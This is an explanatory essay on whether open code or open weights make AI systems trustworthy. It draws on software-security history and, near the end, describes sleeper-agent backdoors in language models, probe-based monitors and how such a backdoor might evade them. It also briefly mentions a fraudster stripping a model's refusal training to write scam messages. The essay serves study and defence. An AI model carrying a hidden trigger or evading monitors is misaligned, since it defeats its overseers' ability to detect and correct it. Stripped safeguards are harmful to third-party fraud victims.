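# Does open-source code or open weights establish trust in AI systems?

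## What can be open in an AI system, and what would it mean to trust one?

An AI system is open if its developer publishes some or all of its parts, so that outsiders can inspect, run or change them. Many people see this as a reason for trust. They argue that if anyone can look inside a system, people will find its faults and tricks, and it will be safe to use. Others reply that inspection cannot replace governance (the rules, duties, checks and sanctions that bind those who build and run a system) or users' understanding of what they are relying on.

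The Open Source Initiative (OSI), an American body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, argues in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) that nobody can fully verify whether a model's output deserves trust without the code and the training data, or at least a detailed account of that data. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, instead emphasizes governance, writing in a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) that the value of a shared resource comes from the rules and institutions around it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar disagreement at a workshop of people from several sectors, who split over whether openness is sufficient or depends on governance and use.

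Part of the trouble is that "open" and "trust" each cover several things.

### The parts of an AI system

In an invented example, a mid-sized bank called Northgate puts a customer-service assistant on its website. Its engineers downloaded a language model instead of training their own, and built a product around it. A customer, Leila, asks the assistant whether she can repay her fixed-rate loan early without a fee. Seven parts of the product affect the answer she gets.

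The application code is ordinary software that Northgate's programmers wrote. It receives Leila's question, fetches her loan terms from the bank's database, passes both to the model and displays the reply. If Northgate published this code, an outsider could check which account details go to the model, whether the bank stores the conversation, and whether staff must approve a refund. The outsider would still not know whether the model states the loan terms correctly.

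Inference code is the program that loads the model and computes a reply. Anyone who reads it can see how the program picks each next word, and can look for ordinary malware. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a review from ETH Zurich, cites research that found malicious code in the loading scripts of some models on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models.

The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns in training and that determine its output. Anyone with the file can run the model, question it at length, repeat the developer's tests and examine its internal computations. They can also compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and compare it with the one the developer published to check whether anyone altered the file before it reached them. But nobody can read weights as a programmer reads code, because no line in the file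 corresponds to a particular rule.

Training data is the material the model learned from: web pages and books in bulk, then smaller sets of example conversations and of preferred and rejected answers. Gary Marcus argues in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that while a developer keeps this data private, outsiders cannot measure its bias towards white men, see how much of it is under copyright, or learn whether it already contained the answers to a favourite benchmark (a standard test of ability). He compares a release of weights alone to a cake without its recipe. In Northgate's case, someone with the data could search it for other banks' fee schedules, which the model might repeat to Leila as if they were Northgate's.

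An outsider can learn from the training code how the developer filtered the data, in what order the model received it, and what behaviour the developer rewarded. A regulator could check whether the developer took care to remove hazardous material. All this assumes that the developer ran the published code on the published data, which outsiders have no practical way to confirm for a large model.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that Northgate places before every conversation: be polite, give no tax advice, and mention the premium account when a customer asks about fees. If the prompt were public, Leila could see the last instruction and give the reply less weight. Debates about openness in AI focus on what the model's developer releases, so they tend to overlook the prompt, which the bank writes.

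The last part is the hosted service, which is the whole assembly running on computers that Northgate owns or rents. It is the only part Leila uses directly. A bank cannot publish a running service as it publishes a file, but it can report which version of the model is in use, when that changed and what went wrong, and it can let an examiner inspect the service. Even if Northgate released the other six parts in full, Leila could not tell from her browser whether the website was running them. The bank is better placed because it holds the weights on its own machines and knows that the developer cannot swap the model overnight. People who say that openness lets "users" check a model usually mean users in Northgate's position.

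### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a chosen partner. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. A fully open model comes with its weights, all or most of its training data, and its training code, so every fully open model is also open-weight. The examples below follow Zingg and colleagues' October 2026 classification.

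| Kind of model | Weights | Training data | Training code | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Private | Private | Private | OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini families |
| Open-weight, nothing more | Public | Private | Private | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek V4, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Large 3 |
| Fully open | Public | All or most of it public | Public | Ai2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia, Switzerland's Apertus 1.5 |

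A few models don't fit neatly into any row. The developers of Spain's ALIA published its weights and training code but not its data, while Zyphra published the weights and data for Zamba2 but not the code. Zingg and colleagues count Nvidia's Nemotron 3 as "fully open" even though Nvidia lacks the right to redistribute some of the data. Other language models generated much of the material Nvidia used to teach it mathematics and coding. A model trained on another model's answers can take on some of that model's traits, and its developer may not know what those traits are.

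The models most people use are also not fully open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of training data that the OSI requires. On the general ability index that Mozilla cites, the top four models on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open-weight. A bank that wants the most capable model it can run itself will probably get the weights but not be able to see the training data.

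### The Open Source AI Definition

Developers and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source". The label brings legal benefits as well as publicity, since the European Union's AI Act lightens some duties for open-source models. Critics call it "open-washing" when a company claims the label but withholds what outsiders would need to scrutinize the model properly.

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) tried to define the term with version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. An AI system qualifies if anyone may use it for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it, without asking permission. These four freedoms come from the free software movement. To exercise them, people need the system in the form best suited to making changes, which for a conventional program means its source code. For a machine-learning system, the OSI requires the weights and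 other parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The description must cover where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it.

A developer can meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI without releasing all the data. The Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts data into four classes. The developer must share data that the law allows anyone to reshare. It must say where to get public data that it may not pass on, and where to get data that is for sale. It must describe data that nobody may share, such as patients' records, in enough detail for a hospital to assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients.

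The OSI's reasons are partly legal. Patients may agree to the use of their records for training but not to publication, and laws that permit training on copyrighted text often don't let the developer redistribute it. Requiring developers to release every training document would confine open-source AI to systems trained on freely shareable material, which are a small niche. The OSI also denies that training data is a kind of source code. People write the Linux kernel line by line, and others can read that code and rebuild the kernel, whereas a language model acquires its behaviour through training that even its makers struggle to repeat. Volunteers who helped draft the definition judged the code for training and data processing more useful than the data itself for modifying a system.

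Critics objected at once. The security technologist Bruce Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that a neural network's training data is its source code, so a definition that lets developers keep it secret makes no sense. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, Bradley Kühn (2024) complains that the public cannot reproduce a system whose training sets stay private, and accuses the OSI of lowering its standard until some existing systems could pass. FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) reports that two early critics still held their views a year later. Amanda Brock of the British group OpenUK wanted to define openness separately for software, data and models. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open-source software, observed that open-washing was as common as before.

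To some extent the two camps are answering different questions. The OSI asked what a person needs in order to modify a system. A good description of the data plus working code may well be enough for that, since many people who adapt a model start from its weights and add their own data. Someone deciding whether to trust the system needs evidence, and a description of a dataset is only the developer's claim about it. Outsiders cannot search a description for leaked test answers or for a document planted to corrupt the model. On trust, the critics have the stronger argument, even if the OSI is right about the law. The OSI does not offer the definition as a mark of safety. It says in its published answers that the definition neither guides nor enforces trustworthy development, and it leaves regulation to "a separate conversation".

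Sources also disagree about whether openness comes in degrees. Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, described open source as a gate that a system either passes or does not, according to the OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). Stinckwich and colleagues treat openness as a matter of degree. A legislator who grants an exemption needs a yes or a no. The label is of little use to Northgate, because each published part permits a different check and the bank has to ask which checks it needs. The wording of the OSI's definition may also change. By November 2026 the OSI had held the first of a series of meetings on the definition's future, announced as the *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

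### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust, an attitude that one party takes towards another, from trustworthiness, the quality that makes the other party deserve it. Bernie Madoff's investors trusted him while he defrauded them for almost two decades, and trusting him more would not have helped them. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) concludes that the proper aim is well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust. To place either well, a person has to judge whether the other party is honest in its claims, competent at the task, and reliable in both.

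O'Neill doubts that transparency helps much with that judgement, because it puts material in the public domain where most people may be unable to find, follow or assess it. In her BBC Reith Lectures, excerpted as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), she argued that the main threat to trust is deception, which can flourish without secrecy. She held that people place trust well when they can trace a particular claim to its source and run some checks on that source. Her remark that "where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust" bears directly on open AI.

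O'Neill was writing about institutions, and some parts of her argument apply to AI better than others. She warns that people may shade the truth when they know their words will become public. That is a fair worry about a developer's documentation, but hardly about a file of weights, which is not a statement. Her point about intelligibility applies better to billions of unlabelled numbers than to any annual report. The remark about proofs shows an ambiguity in the case for openness. Some advocates hope that publication will make trust unnecessary because anyone can check, while others hope only for better evidence about a developer whom people will still have to trust. Making trust unnecessary is much harder to achieve, and is of little direct use to Leila, who will never open the weights file. If openness helps her, it is because somebody competent did the checking, and she then needs some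 reason to trust that person.

### Four things a user may want to trust

People trust one another in some matters and not in others. In O'Neill's example, a parent trusts a schoolteacher to teach arithmetic but not citizenship. Zingg and colleagues distinguish trust in an AI system's developer, in its output and in its capabilities. Their account of who suffers when a model has a flaw suggests adding trust that the system is safe for people who never use it.

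Northgate wants to know that the developer is honest, meaning that it trained the model as it claims and hid nothing inside. A sceptical buyer of ordinary open-source software can, in principle, read the code. With a fully open model, the buyer can confirm that the files are intact, analyse the data and retrain small portions as a rough check, but must still take the developer's word that this data and code produced these weights. Leila has to judge both the developer and the bank.

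She cares about one answer, the one about the fee. Honest development does not guarantee that this answer will be good, because a language model composes new text. Clean data and careful training make a bad answer less likely but don't rule it out. Anyone who checks the published parts can verify at most that the developer tried to train the model to avoid harmful output.

Claimed abilities are easier to check, and openness helps most with checking them. If the developer advertises a high score on a test of financial questions, Northgate can rerun the test on the exact file it will use. A customer of a closed service can rerun it too, but the provider may later put a different model behind the same name. If the training data is public, Northgate can also search it for the test questions, because a model that has already seen the answers may score well without having the skill.

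Whether a model is safe for third parties is a separate question from whether its user can trust it. Suppose a fraudster downloads the model Northgate uses, removes the training that made it refuse to write scam messages, and uses it to deceive another bank's customers. A flaw in ordinary software mostly endangers whoever runs it, so that person has good reason to install the fix. Here, as Zingg and colleagues point out, that incentive disappears. The fraudster does not want a safer version, the victims have nothing to update, and the developer cannot recall the weights. Those customers might have good grounds to wish the model had never been published, even if Northgate has equally good grounds to trust it with questions about loans.

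## Does code that anyone can read make ordinary software safer?

The belief that openness makes AI trustworthy comes largely from ordinary software, where programmers have published source code for decades. Much of the software around Northgate's model is of this kind. The inference code is probably public, and so is the encryption library that protects Leila's connection to the website. If publishing source code has made such programs safer, that is some reason to expect openness to help with AI. The evidence so far that it has made them safer is weak, and it suggests that the benefit depends a good deal on who reads the code.

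### The argument for publishing code

Security engineers trace the argument to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. Kerckhoffs held that a system must stay secure even if an enemy steals it. Only the key has to stay secret, because the system's owners can change a key quickly but cannot redesign the whole system that fast. He did not call for publishing the design, though, and an army could follow his advice while keeping its machines secret.

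The programmer Eric Raymond gave the popular version of the argument that it does in the late 1990s, writing that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. In his fuller wording, enough testers and fellow developers will pin down almost any problem quickly, and somebody will find the fix obvious. This fits faults that people run into while using a program, because they then go looking for the cause. But a security hole usually bothers nobody until an attacker uses it, so ordinary users have no reason to look for it.

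In *Increased security through open source*, Hoepman and Jacobs (2008) define a system's security by the number and severity of its holes, its exposure as the likelihood of a successful attack, and its risk as that likelihood combined with the damage. Publishing the code doesn't change the holes, so security at first stays the same, but exposure rises because attackers can read the code too. In the long run, Hoepman and Jacobs expect security to rise and exposure to fall. Users can hire their own examiner instead of relying on the vendor's, and they can repair a hole themselves if the vendor is slow or has gone out of business. Programmers who know that strangers will read their work also have a reputation to protect.

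Hoepman and Jacobs also doubt that secrecy lasts. Somebody leaked the code of Diebold's American voting machines, and researchers who read it found serious vulnerabilities. When parts of Microsoft's Windows NT code leaked, an attack that exploited it appeared within days. In both cases, buyers had believed the systems were safer than they were. But Hoepman and Jacobs claim only that open source is necessary for building more secure systems. They concede that publishing code doesn't guarantee that any qualified person will examine it, while attackers almost certainly will.

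### How many readers does it take?

A simple model shows what must be true for the "eyeballs" argument to hold. Suppose each reader has a probability p of noticing a certain flaw, independently of the others. Then n readers all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a subtle flaw, each reader's chance of finding it, p, might be 0.01. A hundred readers then have a 63% chance of finding it, and two readers have a 2% chance. The number of readers, n, includes only people who actually read the code, so a library with ten million users and two reviewers has n = 2.

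Real readers also don't find flaws independently, because they learned from similar textbooks, use similar tools and skip the same boring files. If 30% of flaws are of a kind that nobody in the group would recognise, and p is still 0.01 for the rest, the chance that n readers find a randomly chosen flaw is 0.7 × (1 − (1 − p)^n), which cannot exceed 70%.

| People who read the code | Chance of finding a flaw if readers are independent | Chance if nobody can recognise 30% of flaws |
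|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% |
| 500 | 99% | 70% |

Once a group is large, adding one person with different training helps more than adding another thousand people like those already there. One skilled reader can also replace many less skilled ones, since a specialist with a 30% chance of spotting the flaw is about as likely to find it as 35 readers with a 1% chance each.

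### Anderson's argument that attackers gain as much

Attackers can read open code too. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson argued that, under standard assumptions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

He started from a result about software reliability. Suppose that testers try inputs at random, and that bug i remains undetected after t tests with probability e^(−Eᵢt), where Eᵢ measures how easy the bug is to find. The testers find the obvious bugs early and leave many obscure ones. In a large program, the chance that any of the remaining bugs causes a failure on the next test is about K/t, where K depends on how good the code was to begin with, so doubling the amount of testing halves the failure rate.

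If hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find, it slows attackers by a factor of λ, but it slows the defenders' testers by the same factor. Their t tests remove only as many bugs as t/λ tests would have with the source in hand, so somebody who could read the code would now meet a failure at the rate λK/t. The attacker cannot read it and works λ times more slowly, so he meets one at the rate K/t, the same rate as in the open system.

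With λ = 5, 10,000 hours of testing, and K set to 1 for simplicity, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a hole in open code. If the code is closed, the testing is equivalent to only 2,000 hours, but the attacker also works at a fifth of the speed, so finding a hole still takes about 5 × 2,000 = 10,000 hours.

Some readers took this to mean that open systems are never better. Anderson replied in a later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, that the theorem is useful mainly for showing which conditions matter. It holds if there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, the bugs are independent and identically distributed, people discover them at random, and developers fix each one as soon as somebody finds it.

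Developers seldom fix bugs that fast. IBM fixed faults in its mainframe operating system the eighth time customers reported them, and many customers delay installing a fix because they fear it will break something else. Attackers can exploit the bug in the meantime. Bugs are also not always independent. For years, almost no one examined the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

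People don't search for bugs at random either. Volunteers mostly fix the bugs that irritate them, so they are unlikely to give an obscure device driver as much attention as a hostile government might. A closed vendor can also let its own staff read the code while hiding it from attackers, which seems to break the symmetry in the vendor's favour. Anderson answers that tens of thousands of outside testers soon do far more testing than the staff, even if each works only a hundredth as efficiently.

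He thought a different imbalance was more important. Suppose a system has a million bugs, each so rare that finding it would take a billion hours of testing. An attacker needs only one of them and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours testing has about one chance in a thousand of finding that same bug first. This favours attackers whether the code is open or closed, and it is a good reason to design systems that can survive some undiscovered bugs.

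### Comparing open and closed software

Anderson called for data. Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared 17 widely used packages, eight open and nine closed, choosing rivals with similar functions, such as Firefox and Internet Explorer. He took their published vulnerabilities from the US national database as of January 2009 and checked by hand which ones the vendors had patched by the end of February.

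| Median across packages | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of published flaws, on a scale of 0 to 10 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Share of flaws rated highly severe | 30% | 46% |
| Share of flaws still without a patch | 18% | 30% |

The open packages did better on every line, but neither difference in severity was statistically significant by the usual standard. If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in highly severe flaws about 6 times in 100, and one at least as large as the gap in median severity about 11 times in 100. Schryen concluded that the vendor's policy matters more than whether the code is open. Microsoft had left 66% of the published flaws in Internet Explorer 7 unpatched, but only 4% of those in Office 2003. The unpatched share ranged from 5% to 26% among the open packages, so openness may at least prevent the worst neglect.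 In an earlier paper on the same 17 packages, Schryen and Rich (2010) attributed differences in severity to the type of application. For instance, flaws in office software were much more severe than flaws in web servers.

With so few packages, a statistical test could easily miss a real advantage for open software. The results are compatible with either a moderate benefit from openness or none, but they don't fit well with the idea that published code is much safer than closed code.

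All such studies also count only the flaws that people have found and reported. A package with few reported flaws may be well made, or nobody may have looked for them. In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) studied packages from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of reusable JavaScript and Python code. They used automatic scores for good practice, such as reviewing changes before accepting them, and found that packages with higher scores had more reported vulnerabilities. Code review is unlikely to create vulnerabilities, and a likelier explanation is that well-run projects are popular, so more people look for flaws in them.

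In a study that LinuxInsider reported in 2010, Sam Ransbotham of Boston College found that attackers were more likely to exploit known flaws in open software than in closed software. Attacks on flaws in open software also spread sooner and were more numerous. Hoepman and Jacobs had predicted that open software would be more exposed at first. Whether the later benefits make up for this depends on how fast developers write patches and users install them.

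### Do more developers mean more holes?

People often cite one result to refute Raymond. Meneely and Williams (2009), in *Secure open source collaboration*, studied Red Hat's distribution of the Linux kernel, comparing the number of developers who had changed each file with the vulnerabilities later reported in it. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as the rest. Millar (2022), in *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software*, infers that collaboration in open source creates vulnerabilities that may be unavoidable.

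That does not follow, because Meneely and Williams counted people who changed a file, and Raymond's claim is mostly about people who examine one. Unlike reading code, editing it can introduce mistakes. Files that many people change also differ from others in ways that could explain the result. Meneely's 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, reports that developers had made an average of 14 changes to the vulnerable files in the same kernel and four to the others. A frequently changed file may do something complicated, or its problems may have drawn in the extra developers. Such files probably also get more scrutiny afterwards, which matters because the data include only known flaws. Since every file in the comparison was open, the study also cannot show whether closed code would have been safer.

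According to the same dissertation, about 44% of the files with nine or more developers were vulnerable, compared with 3% of the others, but files with that many developers accounted for less than a tenth of all the vulnerable files.

A 2014 study by Meneely and colleagues tests Raymond's claim more directly because it counts reviewers. They analysed 159,254 code reviews in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size. Here too, developers may have asked more people to review the riskier changes. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed security holes. In the simple model, experience raises p, and it seems to matter more than adding another reviewer.

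### Heartbleed, xz Utils and the Swiss voting system

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts a large share of web traffic. A new feature let one computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message and stating the message's length. The other computer would send the same message back. The code never checked the stated length, so an attacker could send one word, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive the word followed by whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, possibly including passwords or the server's private key.

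One developer reviewed the change before it went in and missed the error. The flawed version was public for about two years, until a Google engineer and a Finnish security firm independently found the hole in 2014. OpenSSL then had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* quotes Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, on flaws of this sort: "In these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking." His foundation responded by raising money for neglected projects that much of the internet depends on. Heartbleed is weak evidence against Raymond's claim as he worded it, because the claim requires enough eyeballs and OpenSSL didn't have them. But it is strong evidence that we can't assume a program has enough reviewers because it is popular.

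A single overworked volunteer maintained xz Utils, a small compression tool that is part of most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years, while other accounts, probably run by the same people, pressed the volunteer to share control. Once in charge of releases, Jia Tan added a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines. Most of the backdoor was hidden in files that looked like test data. A script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public repository, where reviewers normally read code.

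Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, exposed the backdoor in March 2024. While measuring performance, he noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. By then the release had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few machines in ordinary use. Freund could trace the delay to its cause because the source was available. But nobody had caught the backdoor by routinely reading the code, and Jia Tan had gained access because the project was open to contributors.

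Hoepman and Jacobs had already answered this objection by pointing out that a project can publish its code without accepting changes from strangers. They argue that the risk of infiltration therefore comes from one way of developing software, not from publishing code. They mention a 2003 attempt to slip a backdoor, disguised as an error check, into Linux. Developers caught that attempt because the altered copy of the code did not match the main record.

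Publication worked much better in Switzerland in 2019. Federal rules required Swiss Post to publish the code of its new online voting system, which the Spanish company Scytl had built. Several servers shuffle the encrypted votes so that nobody can connect a vote with a voter, and each server must produce a mathematical proof that it didn't replace any votes. Auditors had examined the system before publication, but within weeks of the code's release, the researchers Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague showed that whoever ran a server could replace votes and still produce a proof that passed the check. Others found the same flaw independently. The three researchers soon reported another flaw, in the proof that the servers had decrypted the votes correctly.

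After outsiders found the shuffling error, Swiss Post admitted that somebody had noticed it in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Swiss Post kept the system out of the May 2019 votes and later abandoned that version.

The few Swiss readers specialized in this kind of cryptography and had a strong reason to look before an election. The authorities could also keep the system out of use until someone had dealt with the findings. OpenSSL's code was just as public, but it had neither of these advantages for two years.

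### Does the program match the code?

People who read source code also have to assume that the program on their computer was built from it. A program called a compiler translates source code into the machine code that the computer runs. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained how a compiler could add malicious code that isn't in a program's source.

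Suppose an attacker changes a compiler so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password that always works. Anyone who reads the compiler's source will notice the change, so the attacker also makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker compiles this version once and then deletes both changes from the source. The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, but the login program still accepts the secret password. Recompiling both programs does not help, because the altered compiler inserts the changes again.

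In 2005, the American computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a practical reply called diverse double-compiling, which needs a second compiler from an unrelated maker.

1. Use the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. The result behaves as that source prescribes, although its machine code looks different because another compiler produced it.
2. Use this result to translate the same source code again.
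3. Compare the outcome, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

If the suspect compiler is clean, the two files should be identical, because compilers that behave the same way produced both from the same source. If it contains Thompson's trick, the files will differ, unless somebody has planted the same trick in the second compiler. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt every compiler that a checker might pick. The user still has to trust something, but that trust is now much harder to exploit. Wheeler later ran the check on a version of GCC, a widely used compiler, and the files matched.

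His method works only if the same source and the same compiler always give the same output. Reproducible builds extend this requirement to software in general, so that anyone can compile the source code and check that the result matches the developer's distributed program bit for bit. Ordinary builds often don't match because details such as a date or a folder name end up in the finished file. Volunteers at Debian, a major Linux distribution, have worked since 2013 to remove such differences. If several independent groups rebuild a program and get the same result, a user who cannot compile anything needs to trust only that they are not all lying. AI has no ready equivalent, since training a large model again does not normally give the same weights.

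Reproducible builds let people check that a program was built from a given source, but somebody still has to judge whether that source is safe. They would not have stopped the xz backdoor by themselves, because a volunteer who built the program from the tampered release package would have reproduced the backdoor. Comparing that package with the public repository would have revealed the extra script.

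### AI as a reader of code

The main weakness of the many-eyes argument has been that few people have the skills to check the code, and AI has begun to ease that shortage. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for security flaws in important software. Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), also covers the company's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

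Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in these projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Experts, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They confirmed that 1,587 (91%) were real and that 1,094 were high or critical. One real flaw was in wolfSSL, a well-regarded encryption library that runs on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors.

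Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the same model. Firefox has been open source for over two decades, and its many skilled reviewers had evidently missed these vulnerabilities.

In the simple model, a capable AI system has a high p and is cheap to run on code that no volunteer would bother to read. But every copy has the same blind spots, so running it a hundred times is not equivalent to hiring a hundred independent readers. The code also doesn't need to be public. Anthropic's partners used the model on their own code, some of it private. When code is public, outsiders, including attackers, can search it this way without the owner's permission. Anthropic expected other companies to have equally capable models soon.

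Repairs have not kept pace with discovery. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies who maintain the open-source projects, and they had patched 75. The company said that most of the reports were recent and that it had probably missed some of the patches. It also said that maintainers were overloaded, partly by many poor AI-generated bug reports from elsewhere, and that some had asked it to slow down. Firms using another Claude model on their own code patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, helped by staff who could fix them directly. Anderson's theorem assumes that developers fix bugs as soon as somebody finds them, and faster discovery makes that assumption less realistic.

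Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that the company was withholding details and asking for trust. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since publishing them would help attackers. But until the patches are out, the public must rely on Anthropic and its partner firms for the totals. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would get access.

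A mathematical proof can show that a program has no bugs of a precisely defined kind, which finding bugs one at a time cannot do. Until recently, experts needed years to write such a proof for a real program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and a company called Theorem started with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to try to make it crash. Software converted each test into a precise claim about every possible input up to a set size, which Claude then had to prove.

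The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to a Russian-language report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). No human will read them, but none needs to, because a small program called a proof checker examines every step and rejects any invalid proof. As the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann had explained in *Prediction* (2025), it therefore doesn't matter if the AI system that wrote the proof sometimes makes things up. Users do have to trust the checker, which is short enough for experts to verify. Onora O'Neill remarked that people with proofs don't need trust, and this comes closer to that situation than anything else in software. Since the proofs concern compiled code, a compromised compiler like Thompson's could not insert undetected a fault of the kind they rule out.

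While attempting the proofs, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One was a memory error in libexpat, a common library for reading structured documents.

The guarantees are narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 specified ways into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of Linux running on one type of processor, RISC-V. Within those bounds, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but it might still give a wrong answer. A backdoor that opened quietly for the holder of a secret key would not violate the guarantees, because opening it would not cause a crash.

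A proof can rule out more than crashes only if somebody has written down exactly what the program should do. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows its published specification. Northgate could ask for similar proofs about the code that fetches Leila's loan terms, but not about the model's reply to her, because nobody knows how to write a specification that separates every good answer from every bad one.

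## What can be learned about a model by examining its weights?

Northgate cannot get a proof about the model's reply to Leila, but it has the weights behind that reply. Together, the weights and the inference code determine how the model responds to every possible input, including inputs no tester has thought of. An examiner who could read the weights would not need to wait for the model to misbehave. Researchers can learn something about a model's behavior from its weights, but much less than a programmer can learn about a program from its source code.

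### Why weights do not read like code

A tiny neural network shows what an examiner would like to be able to do. It takes a single number x and computes

f(x) = max(0, x) − 50 · max(0, x − 100)

Here max(0, x) means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and each of the two terms is one unit of the network. When x is between 0 and 100, the second unit contributes nothing and the network returns its input, so 7 gives 7. Above 100, the second unit becomes active and the output drops by 49 each time x increases by 1. An input of 101 gives 51, 102 gives 2, and 110 gives −390.

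Someone who tried a thousand numbers between 0 and 100 would conclude that the network copies its input. Anyone reading the weights, however, would see from the −100 and the −50 that its behaviour changes above 100, without having to run it. People who ask for open weights often hope for this sort of discovery.

Language models contain similar units, but billions of weights connect them. A unit deep inside one combines thousands of unlabeled numbers from earlier units. An idea such as early repayment normally corresponds to a pattern across many units, and each unit is part of many patterns. An individual weight has no meaning of its own either. If the toy network's first term were ½ · max(0, 2x), the file would hold different numbers, but the network would behave exactly the same. A condition on text, such as "the customer has mentioned a rival bank", might depend on millions of weights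 that also affect other outputs.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can hide malware in the files that load a model, or train a backdoor into the weights so that a certain phrase triggers a certain behaviour. Unlike the backdoor in xz Utils, a backdoor in the weights contains no script that an engineer could open and read.

### What white-box access allows

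Researchers usually study a model by running it and observing what happens inside, rather than by reading the weights file directly. As the model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Someone with white-box access can record and alter these numbers, while someone with black-box access, such as a customer of a closed service, sees only what goes in and what comes out.

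The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to tell two kinds of activations apart. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews experiments with sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appears. Probes detected when such a model was about to misbehave with a score above 99%. This roughly means that a probe given one activation from a misbehaving run and one from a normal run would tell them apart more than 99 times in 100. Some of these probes had learned only from generic pairs of prompts that did not contain the trigger.

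But this kind of probe detects a backdoor only once its trigger appears. Northgate could run one alongside its assistant as a monitor, but could not use it to establish in advance that the model has no backdoor. The same review warns that the signal may be missing in other model families, or in a backdoor trained to evade the probe.

A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down further. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations, x, as the sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

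x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each pattern d is a feature, and the h in front of it measures how strongly that feature is present. For any token, almost every h is zero, which is why the method has "sparse" in its name. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is active, so the label is an informed guess. They can test the guess by removing the feature, or by adding more of it while the model writes, which is a form of steering. If adding a supposed French feature makes an English text continue in French, the feature influences which language the model writes in.

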